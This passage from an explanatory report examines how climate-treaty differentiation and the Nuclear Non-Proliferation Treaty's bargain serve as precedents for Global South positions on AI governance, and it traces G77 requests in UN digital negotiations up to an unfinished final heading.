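# Climate equity and nuclear nonproliferation as precedents in the Global South's positions on AI risk

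## What do the climate and nuclear treaties promise developing countries?

Governments and commentators in developing countries often draw on two older sets of agreements when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI): the UN climate treaties, which began in 1992, and the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026), prepared for a July session in Geneva, the Global Digital Justice Forum proposed applying a principle of climate policy to digital technology and AI. The same month, Ahmad's *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026) likened American terms for access to AI to the terms on which the United States offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s.

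The forum, a civil society coalition, acknowledges that the climate principle in digital cooperation "may just be an analogy" so far. Ahmad, writing in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, has in mind Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's December 1953 offer at the UN. The NPT formalized a similar exchange fifteen years later. How well either comparison fits depends on what states agreed to, and the treaty texts are more specific, and in places weaker, than the speeches that invoke them.

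### Terms

The Global South is a political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Their views differ. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the prime minister of Barbados wanted AI rules that every state has had the opportunity to shape, while the president of Argentina promised not to regulate AI preemptively (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). More than 130 developing countries negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77 and China (G77), which is named for its 77 founding members.

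Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes a lot of processing power, or compute, usually on specialised chips. Governments can restrict the supply of these chips through export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to supply certain goods or technology abroad. They have less control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Pacing, a term that became common in 2026, means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

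### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is the principle that all states must act on a shared problem, but their duties vary with how much they contributed to it and how much they can do about it. Its best-known statement is Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a non-binding declaration that governments adopted at a summit in Rio de Janeiro. Principle 7 gives states these responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". In it, developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility of their own because of the "pressures their societies place on the global environment" and the "technologies and financial resources they command". *The final package* (1992), a July summary in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, describes industrialised countries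 as more responsible for the clean-up but also more capable of it.

A country can be asked to do more on two separate grounds: its past contribution to the problem and its present capacity to act. The first is close to the idea that the polluter should pay, which the declaration contains as Principle 16, and it still applies if the country becomes poor. The second would grow or shrink with national income, and would apply even to a rich country that had never burned coal. In 1992 both grounds applied to nearly the same countries, so negotiators could agree on Principle 7 without settling which mattered more.

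The basis for developed countries' responsibility matters because money owed for damage is a debt, while money given because the giver can afford it is closer to aid. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) recounts that developing countries rallied behind common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) because they believed industrialised nations had produced the accumulated stock of greenhouse gases and should make commitments to match. At Rio, developed countries conceded less. They acknowledged a responsibility "in the international pursuit of sustainable development" without admitting liability, and Principle 13 leaves liability and compensation to the further development of international law.

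The climate convention, which the United Nations (1992) opened for signature at the same summit, is a binding treaty. Under Article 3.1, its parties should protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries "should take the lead". The principle includes the capacity ground through the words "respective capabilities". The contribution ground appears in the preamble, where the parties note that the "largest share of historical and current global emissions" came from developed countries. Article 3.1 uses only "should", but Article 4 sets out firmer duties in layers.

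Every party to the convention must compile an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, run national programmes to limit them and adapt to warming, and report on what it does. Annex I, as adopted in 1992, lists 35 industrialised states and the European Economic Community, which must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels. Annex II lists 24 of these states and the Community, which must pay the agreed full costs of developing countries' reporting and the agreed full incremental costs of their climate measures, roughly the extra cost of a cleaner choice over the one the country would otherwise have made. The money has to be "new and additional", so in principle a donor cannot relabel its existing aid. Annex II parties must also take "all practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance the transfer of technology. UN negotiators call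 finance, technology transfer and capacity-building the means of implementation, because they help developing countries carry out an agreement.

The eleven states on Annex I but not on Annex II were all former communist countries moving to market economies, including Russia, Ukraine and Poland. They had to limit emissions, with some flexibility, but did not have to finance other countries. The convention does not explain why, but the two grounds for differentiation suggest an obvious reason: heavy industry had made these countries large emitters, and economic collapse had left them with little money to give.

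The lists have trouble with change in the other direction. South Korea and Singapore, both wealthy today, were on neither. A review of the annexes was due by the end of 1998, but Article 4.2 allows for changes only "with the approval of the Party concerned". A developing country could therefore grow rich without taking on a rich country's duties unless it volunteered. (The parties have since amended both lists.)

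For developing countries, the most useful sentence in the convention is probably Article 4.7. It says that how far they carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of the promises on finance and technology, and will take into account that development and the eradication of poverty are their "first and overriding priorities". On either of two readings of "will depend", rich countries have to keep their promises first. It can be read as a forecast, since a poor country cannot build what it cannot pay for, or as a condition, under which a country that receives nothing owes correspondingly less.

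The convention also gives developing countries some protection against other states' climate measures. Article 3.5 says that measures to combat climate change, "including unilateral ones", should not amount to arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Article 4.8 requires the parties to consider the needs of developing countries that are harmed by the response to climate change, as oil exporters might be. Climate law has therefore recognized from the start that a rich country's protective measure may also act as a trade barrier.

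The Kyoto Protocol, a United Nations (1997) treaty under the convention, drew the line between the groups at its sharpest. Annex I countries together had to bring their emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Each received a budget under this formula:

allowed emissions for 2008–2012 = emissions in the base year (normally 1990) × the country's percentage in Annex B × 5

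A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 per cent of that level could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Kyoto Protocol* lists agreed cuts of 8 per cent for the members of the European Union, 7 per cent for the United States, and 6 per cent for Japan and Canada. Russia only had to keep its emissions level, and Australia and Iceland could increase theirs.

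Developing countries had no emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Article 10 repeats the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR) and sets tasks for every party, such as better emissions data, "without introducing any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I". *Kyoto Protocol*, the climate secretariat's summary of the treaty, attributes the "heavier burden on developed nations" to more than 150 years of industrial activity, so it justifies that burden only by their contribution to the problem. Developing countries could take part through the clean development mechanism of Article 12. An Annex I country could meet part of its target with certified emission reductions from projects in a developing country, and a share of the proceeds would help the most vulnerable countries adapt to climate change.

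In 2015 the parties to the climate convention loosened this division in the *Paris Agreement*. Every country must prepare a national contribution and submit a new one every five years. The agreement still refers to developed and developing countries but does not list them in an annex. It says developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute emissions cuts across the whole economy, and it encourages developing countries to move towards such targets without setting a deadline. Article 4.5 retains the promise of support for developing countries.

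Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the CBDR phrase. Because circumstances change, a country that was poor in 1992 can no longer justify its position just by pointing to a list. The added words are useful to rich countries too, because each government describes its own circumstances and sets its own target. Diplomats from developing countries often defend their policy space, a government's freedom to choose its own rules and development strategy. The agreement leaves much of that freedom to every country, including the largest emitters.

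### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT grew out of a fear, shared by the United States and the Soviet Union, that nuclear weapons would spread. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recounts President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. The two superpowers then formed what Robichaud calls a tacit partnership to limit the spread, and serious negotiations started in 1965. The first governments signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (1968).

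Most developing countries voted for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the UN in 1968. Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, along with Albania and Cuba, according to the list of votes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) printed with the treaty. India, Brazil, Argentina and Algeria were among the 21 countries that abstained. The treaty makes the IAEA, a UN-linked body in Vienna, responsible for inspections.

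Under Article I of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Article I does not require nuclear-weapon states to stop making weapons for themselves.

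Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all the relevant material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it is. The nuclear-weapon states accept no such duty over their own civilian plants. Paragraph 2 bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. For the benefit of importers, paragraph 3 provides that safeguards should avoid "hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties".

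Article IV contains most of what the non-nuclear-weapon states receive. All parties have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination", provided they keep to Articles I and II. They also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help must cooperate with the others, with consideration for "the needs of the developing areas of the world". The article does not specify a sum, a schedule or what a supplier must hand over.

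Article IV is also in tension with Article II, because the plants that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Robichaud notes that the treaty's wide leeway on peaceful uses may extend to enrichment and to reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. A state can come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon while still meeting its obligations. A supplier that takes Article II seriously therefore has a reason to withhold the technology that a developing country believes Article IV entitles it to.

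Article V of the NPT, now mainly of historical interest, dealt with nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which some planners in the 1960s expected to use for digging harbours and canals. Its pricing rule was that non-nuclear-weapon states would get the benefits at as low a charge as possible, excluding research and development costs. This was an early promise similar to what the AI debate calls benefit-sharing, meaning arrangements that give states without frontier AI a share of its gains through access, money or know-how.

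The disarmament pledge is a single sentence, Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article binds all parties, though only some have nuclear weapons to give up. It commits them to negotiate, and it sets no date for disarmament, because "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race. The preamble includes the more ambitious aim of eliminating nuclear weapons from national arsenals, but a preamble does not impose duties.

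The provisions above depend on which states count as nuclear-weapon states, which Article IX.3 defines as those that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. The treaty names no countries, but five had done so by that date: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The deadline had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no other state could still qualify. India exploded a device in 1974 but still counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, which it could join only by giving up its nuclear weapons. Each of the five can also block any change to the cut-off, because Article VIII requires the votes of all nuclear-weapon states that are parties for an amendment.

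The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't explicitly give the five recognized nuclear-weapon states a right to their weapons, but it doesn't forbid them to have any. Its ban on making and acquiring nuclear weapons applies only to the other parties, and Article VI commits the five only to negotiate on disarmament. Whether this arrangement was meant to be temporary has long been disputed. Those who think it was can cite the preamble and Article X, which provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

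### Who gives what

Many readers interpret these articles as a nuclear bargain in which most states renounce nuclear weapons and in return get peaceful technology and a pledge of disarmament, though the treaty never says "in return". Robichaud describes the usual three pillars of non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use, but takes non-proliferation to have been the central focus. On that view, the other two look more like inducements than equal parts of a contract. The idea of a bargain also leaves out that non-nuclear-weapon states give one another some assurance that a neighbour who has signed is not building a bomb.

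| | Climate convention and Kyoto | NPT |
|---|---|---|
| What the more powerful group gives | Emission cuts; from Annex II countries, finance and technology too | No transfer of weapons; peaceful cooperation; talks on disarmament |
| What that group gets | Wider participation, and credits from projects abroad | Fewer nuclear rivals, with its own arsenals intact |
| What the other states give | Emissions data, national programmes and reports | Renunciation of nuclear weapons, and acceptance of safeguards |
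| What the other states get | Money, know-how and no Kyoto targets | Access to peaceful technology, a disarmament pledge and some assurance about neighbours |

The treaties differ in what a developing country can do if the promises made to it are not kept. Article 4.7 of the climate convention ties how far developing countries carry out their commitments to the finance and technology they receive. The NPT has no such link, so a non-nuclear-weapon state still may not build a bomb and must still admit inspectors even if the five nuclear-weapon states do not disarm. It can protest at the review conferences, normally held every five years, or withdraw under Article X, which requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests.

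The climate and nuclear treaties both treat countries unequally by design, but in opposite directions. Under the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), powerful countries have greater obligations. Most Western countries industrialized early, which put them on the lists of those that must cut emissions first and provide funding, while the Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows powerful countries weapons that it forbids to others, exempting those that tested one before 1967. China benefited from both arrangements, since it had no Kyoto target and is one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. India had no Kyoto target either, but it first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late for the NPT exemption.

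## How far were those promises kept?

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries limit their emissions and adapt to climate change. They first reached that sum in 2022. The delay, and a long dispute over how to count the money, give developing countries reason to ask what a promise of support in an AI agreement would be worth. The nuclear record gives them another reason, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to negotiate on disarmament. Both records also include successes that critics tend to leave out.

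### The $100 billion and its successor

The standard count comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states. It has tracked the pledge since 2015 at the request of donor countries. By its count, developed countries provided or mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. The latest figures, in the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), are $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024.

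These totals include grants, loans at their full face value and private investment that public money helped to attract. Loans made up 67 per cent of public climate finance in 2024 and grants 29 per cent, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. All of that year's growth came from private money, which rose by a third to $30.5 billion while public finance slipped to $101.6 billion, AFP reported in eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*.

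Critics object mainly to the loans. Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a note for the charity Oxfam, estimated what developed countries actually gave up. Their method amounts to this:

effort = sum committed × share that serves climate aims × share given away

A grant is given away in full. For a loan, the amount given away is the sum lent minus the present value of the repayments. Suppose a government lends $100 million for ten years at 1 per cent interest, with the principal due at the end. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the repayments are worth about $69 million today, so the lender gives away about $31 million. If climate is only a secondary aim of the project, the low-end estimate counts 30 per cent of that, or roughly $9 million. On this basis, Kowalzig and colleagues put the real effort in 2024 at $32.5–44.5 billion, at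 most about a third of the OECD total.

They accept that the official figures are correct under the rules developed countries agreed for measuring the goal. The 2009 pledge was to "mobilise" money from public and private sources, so a broad count fits its wording. A loan on market terms may cost the lender nothing, but it still helps a borrower that would pay more elsewhere. However, the climate convention requires "new and additional" money to cover agreed costs, and the OECD count does not show whether the money meets that requirement. Developed countries met the 2009 pledge late and by a measure that favours them, and they have also resisted compulsory reporting of the grant value of their loans.

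Climate finance to low-income countries fell despite the overall increase, from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024, by the OECD's count. The 2024 figure was about 7 per cent of that year's total. The sums are also small beside the need, which Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) puts at $1–1.5 trillion a year in public money, counted by its grant value.

At Baku in November 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and called on all actors to raise $1.3 trillion from all sources. Immediately after the conference president gavelled the decision through, India's delegate, Chandni Raina, objected that the sum was paltry, that the document was an optical illusion, and that the president had not let India speak before the decision. Kowalzig and colleagues point out that the text does not specify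 how much of the $300 billion developed countries must provide themselves, or whether voluntary contributions from developing countries count towards it.

New pledges have since fallen sharply. Most donors' multi-year plans ended in 2025, and by November 2026 only five countries had announced new ones, with the United Kingdom the only major donor among them. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculated that public pledges had fallen from around $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Germany, France and Japan could still announce plans, so this figure covers only pledges made so far and is not a forecast of spending. The Group of 77 also complained that month about cuts to existing funds. It said the latest replenishment of the Global Environment Facility was 27 per cent smaller than the one before, and that developed countries had announced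 they would halve signed contributions to the Green Climate Fund.

### Loss and damage, the world court and the American exit

Countries cannot adapt to some climate harm, such as land lost to the sea or a flood that destroys a year's output. Negotiators call this loss and damage, and in 2022 they agreed to create a fund for it. By late 2025 governments had pledged roughly $800 million to the fund. In a widely used estimate, the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino put such damage in developing countries at $290–580 billion a year by 2030. The Group of 77 reported in November 2026 that requests to the fund were more than eight times the money available. The fund falls far short of the need, but no donor has broken a promise to pay it a particular sum. Contributions are voluntary, and developed countries have always refused to treat them as compensation.

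A stronger legal argument came in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate duties. The court held that common but differentiated responsibilities should guide how states read the climate treaties, and that each state's burden should reflect its historical and current emissions and its present capabilities. It added that a state's status as developed or developing can change, which China and the Gulf states may find less welcome.

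On finance, according to CARE's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), the court held that developed countries must provide money in a manner and at a level that allows the world to meet the Paris Agreement's aims. That is more demanding than a duty to pay something. But the court did not set a total or each donor's share, and its advisory opinions do not bind states. A country seeking reparation would still have to show a sufficiently direct link between another state's wrongful conduct and its own loss.

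The court also found that states have climate duties under customary international law, which apply even outside the treaties. This matters because the United States, the largest historical emitter, is leaving those treaties. It signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. It left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, the same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Gabbatiss expects no new climate finance from the United States. For developing countries, this is a different problem from late payment, because an election in one country can remove the largest economy from an agreement that everyone else negotiated with its participation in mind.

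The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its planned political agreement, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours. The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Governments also did not settle a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, though they adopted limited decisions on other items, including support for countries struck by disasters.

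Accounts differ on who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. It reports that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. It also reports that the Global South was itself divided over that language, with some small island states and least developed countries joining the EU in pressing for it and the Arab and African groups opposing it.

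### Warheads and the 1995 extension

The NPT did not stop the arms race "at an early date". The Soviet Union more than tripled its arsenal between 1970 and 1985. When the treaty's parties met in 1995 to decide its future, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had about as many warheads as they did when it took effect.

| Year | Estimated warheads | |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 38,000 (the five) | NPT takes effect |
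| 1986 | about 70,300 (world) | Peak |
| 1995 | about 39,000 (the five) | Parties extend the NPT indefinitely |
| January 2026 | 12,187 (world) | Latest estimate |

The world's total of nuclear warheads has fallen greatly since 1986. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) date most of the fall to the 1990s and caution against crediting recent arms control agreements for it. They find that the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

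The number of usable nuclear weapons is rising again. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026), roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). China, which negotiates alongside the Group of 77, has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. France ordered an increase in March 2026. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

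In 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states had some leverage, because the parties could have renewed the treaty only for a fixed period. Some non-aligned countries, including Indonesia, wanted that. Instead the parties made the treaty permanent as part of a package that South Africa helped to broker. The package included a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the five nuclear-weapon states recommitted to one treaty banning nuclear tests and another banning production of the uranium and plutonium used in weapons.

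The results are poor. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because several states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. Formal negotiations on weapons material have barely begun, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The wording of the extension left little to enforce. The decision, as reprinted by America's Best History, extends the treaty while "emphasizing" the decisions on review and disarmament, but does not make the extension depend on them. The non-nuclear-weapon states had traded their chance to let the treaty lapse for a programme of work.

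### Three failed conferences

At the 2000 review conference, states without nuclear weapons obtained an "unequivocal undertaking" from the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2010 they obtained a plan of action. The parties have not agreed on a final document since. The failure in May 2026 was the third in a row, which had never happened before, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

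*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the three failures to immediate causes that had little in common, so they should not be counted as three refusals to disarm. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, a dispute that did concern a promise from 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to mentions of the Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupies. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

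The drafts from 2026 are better evidence for the disarmament complaint than the collapse itself. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing the number and role of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that by the fourth revision, delegates had cut or weakened the disarmament section's call for a successor to New START, its criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Many non-nuclear-weapon states believed they had received that last assurance in 1995. The final draft, which the conference did not adopt, called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future talks.

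Afterwards Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said the group had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Many countries without nuclear weapons had already turned to a separate treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party, with no exception for the five nuclear-weapon states. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it has not removed any warheads. Its supporters, most of them developing countries, wanted to stigmatise nuclear weapons and to show that they were no longer willing to wait for the five to act.

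### Was disarmament the price of renunciation?

How serious this record is depends on what Article VI of the NPT requires. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, reads the treaty as a "grand bargain" in which disarmament is part of the exchange. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner has argued that the nuclear-weapon states wrongly place non-proliferation above the treaty's other two pillars. Supporters of this view also cite a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice unanimously found a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and to "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, which is harder than only holding them.

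Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and diplomat, defended the narrower reading in 2007. He argued that states undertook to pursue negotiations, and that no state can promise others will agree. The treaty's text supports this reading, since it does not tie renunciation to disarmament. The 1996 opinion was advisory, and a review conference cannot amend the treaty. The historical evidence is mixed. Non-nuclear states pressed for a disarmament article in the 1960s, which suggests it mattered to their consent, but they accepted one without a timetable.

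The courts have not settled the question. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, brought cases over disarmament in 2014. Two years later, the International Court of Justice dismissed the one against the United Kingdom by the president's casting vote after the judges split eight to eight. The court found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began, so it did not rule on whether the United Kingdom had complied with Article VI.

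Under either reading, the five recognised powers must negotiate in good faith, but they have no disarmament negotiations under way, and the states without nuclear weapons are still waiting for talks. Each of the five can blame the others. At the 2026 conference the United States said it had proposed multilateral talks because all five have duties under Article VI. China refused, and accused Washington of trying to shift onto others its "special and primary responsibilities" as the country with the largest arsenal, though by SIPRI's estimates Russia's is larger. China was in effect asking for differentiated responsibilities in disarmament, with the biggest arsenals cut first. Russia had offered to respect New START's limits for another year.

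The legal reading affects what a disappointed country may do. If other states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for disarmament, a state can argue that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain and that its own commitment is open to question. If Article VI is a separate duty, the state's own obligations stand. Almost all developing countries have acted on the second reading, whatever they say about the first. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the 2026 conference that nuclear-weapon states are wrong to assume this restraint will last without disarmament.

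### What developing countries did receive

Nuclear weapons spread far less than governments had feared. After India's test in 1974, the American Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries with the potential and incentives to build them. According to Robichaud in Asterisk, only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa built them, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. More than 110 countries now belong to treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of whole regions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*. Nonproliferation benefits developing countries directly. Brazil and Argentina, for example, each gave up a nuclear programme that could have threatened the other.

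The NPT only partly explains the success of nonproliferation. Robichaud also credits security guarantees to allies, sanctions, military force and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb. The success consists largely of non-nuclear-weapon states keeping their side of the treaty, so it supports their complaint about the nuclear-weapon states' side as much as it answers it.

They also received peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA runs technical cooperation projects in about 150 countries and territories, in fields such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and groundwater management. Voluntary contributions pay for most of this work. The more sensitive technologies became harder to buy after 1974. A country had a fair chance of getting help with radiotherapy machines and trained staff, but usually not with enriching its own uranium. Climate finance also grew, by 64 per cent between 2020 and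 2024 on the OECD count, though the criticisms of that count still apply.

### Grounds for distrust

The $100 billion pledge had a figure and a deadline, so everyone could see when developed countries missed it, and they eventually reached the figure. Article VI has neither, and after 56 years each nuclear-weapon state can still maintain that it complies. Developing countries therefore have good reason to distrust open-ended promises and to want sums, dates and counting rules in writing before they accept obligations. Missing a deadline can still damage trust, even if the promise is eventually kept. Sehr Raheja, an analyst at the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, told Down To Earth that "a two-year delay is significant" and that the reliance on loans deepened concerns. The 1995 extension also suggests that developing countries should be wary of permanently giving up leverage in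 exchange for promises of later negotiation.

The record gives weaker support to the claim that such agreements are a trick played on the poor. The NPT has left most developing countries without nuclear-armed neighbours, and the climate treaties have brought money that few donors would have offered without them. The failures also do not divide neatly between North and South. China is building up its arsenal faster than any other country, and the British and American records on climate finance now differ widely. A government's history of paying, or of staying in treaties, is a better guide to whether it will keep its next promise than its status as a developed country. Broken promises of help are also not evidence about the danger an agreement addresses.

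## Who has asked for common but differentiated responsibilities in digital and AI agreements?

The Group of 77 and China (G77) has asked for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in a UN agreement on digital technology, but not in its main statements on AI. In 2025 it proposed including the phrase in a UN declaration on digital development, and it expressed regret when the General Assembly adopted the declaration without the phrase on 17 December. Demands to apply the principle to AI have come mostly from civil society, above all the Global Digital Justice Forum.

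The G77 does ask for policy space and for much of what the climate treaties promise, including finance and technology transfer. But a government can meet a request for training with one programme and consider the matter closed. If it had accepted a principle of unequal duties, developing countries could make new requests as the technology changed, without arguing again about why richer countries should do more.

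### The Global Digital Compact

Developing countries had an early chance to raise the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in the talks on the Global Digital Compact. Governments adopted this non-binding agreement in September 2024 as an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future. On AI, they committed to study where the technology is heading, make national approaches compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. The compact also led to a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

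The G77 was fairly content with how those talks began. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), delivered that February, the Ugandan diplomat Marvin Ikondere thanked the Zambian and Swedish ambassadors running the talks for a balanced outline.

Parts of the group's position paper on the compact survive in its later edits to another UN text, which cite the paper. In these passages the group argues that no single country or small group should control the internet's core infrastructure, and that each state has a sovereign right to set its own rules for internet use. It wants governments to hold technology companies under their jurisdiction accountable for what they do abroad. It also asks donors for money that recipients can spend on their own priorities.

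When the group wanted language on CBDR in 2025, it cited the Sevilla Commitment, the outcome of a UN conference on development finance held that summer, rather than the compact or this paper. The phrase therefore probably didn't enter digital diplomacy through the compact talks, though some delegations may have raised it there without success.

### One sentence in a long draft

The dispute over the phrase arose in WSIS+20, a review of progress that governments had agreed to hold twenty years after the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). That UN summit, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, set goals for spreading the benefits of the internet. The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya ran the review's negotiations. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a commentary on an internet industry site, they issued an outline in June 2025 and, at the end of August, a first full text (the "zero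 draft") that drew more than 100 written comments.

Finance was the G77's main concern from the start. *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports that the group described finance as a structural barrier. The group said developing countries still lacked predictable, concessional funding for digital technology, and it wanted renewed commitments from developed countries and international lenders.

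The G77 asked for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in its marked-up copy of the United Nations' *Zero Draft*. It rewrote much of the draft and added dozens of paragraphs, but it named the principle only once, in a new paragraph for the section on environmental impacts. That paragraph would have had governments reaffirm all the principles of the 1992 Rio Declaration, including CBDR "as set out in principle 7 thereof".

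That was a modest request. Governments had accepted Principle 7 in 1992, and the group took its wording from a document that the General Assembly had endorsed in August 2025. The surrounding paragraphs dealt with the energy demand of data centres, electronic waste and critical minerals. The group also asked for clean energy technology for data centres and for long-term, low-interest loans from developed countries. In this context, the sentence would have applied an environmental principle to the environmental effects of digital technology, without establishing that countries with advanced AI owe something to countries without it.

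In its edits to the AI section, the group never mentions the principle, but it does ask some countries to do more than others. One paragraph encourages "developed countries and those developing countries in a position to do so" to expand training, technical assistance and technology transfer. This wording differentiates countries by capacity. It is more up to date than the climate convention's lists because it would cover a developing country that had become rich or technically advanced.

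Elsewhere the group came closer to differentiation by contribution. It wanted states to control the technology companies under their jurisdiction, and said that those that failed to do so would be "responsible for knowingly violating" the sovereignty, security and public order of other states. Few countries are home to companies able to affect other states in this way, so the duty would have fallen on only a few governments. This claim is much stronger than the sentence about Rio because it would make a government answerable for harm its companies cause abroad.

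The group also drew on the summit's own promises. It proposed reviving the 2003 "Digital Solidarity Agenda" and the voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund from the 2005 Tunis text, and it repeated the old target that developed countries should give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Developing countries could thus use the history of digital diplomacy to argue for support without relying on climate law.

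### What the revisions kept

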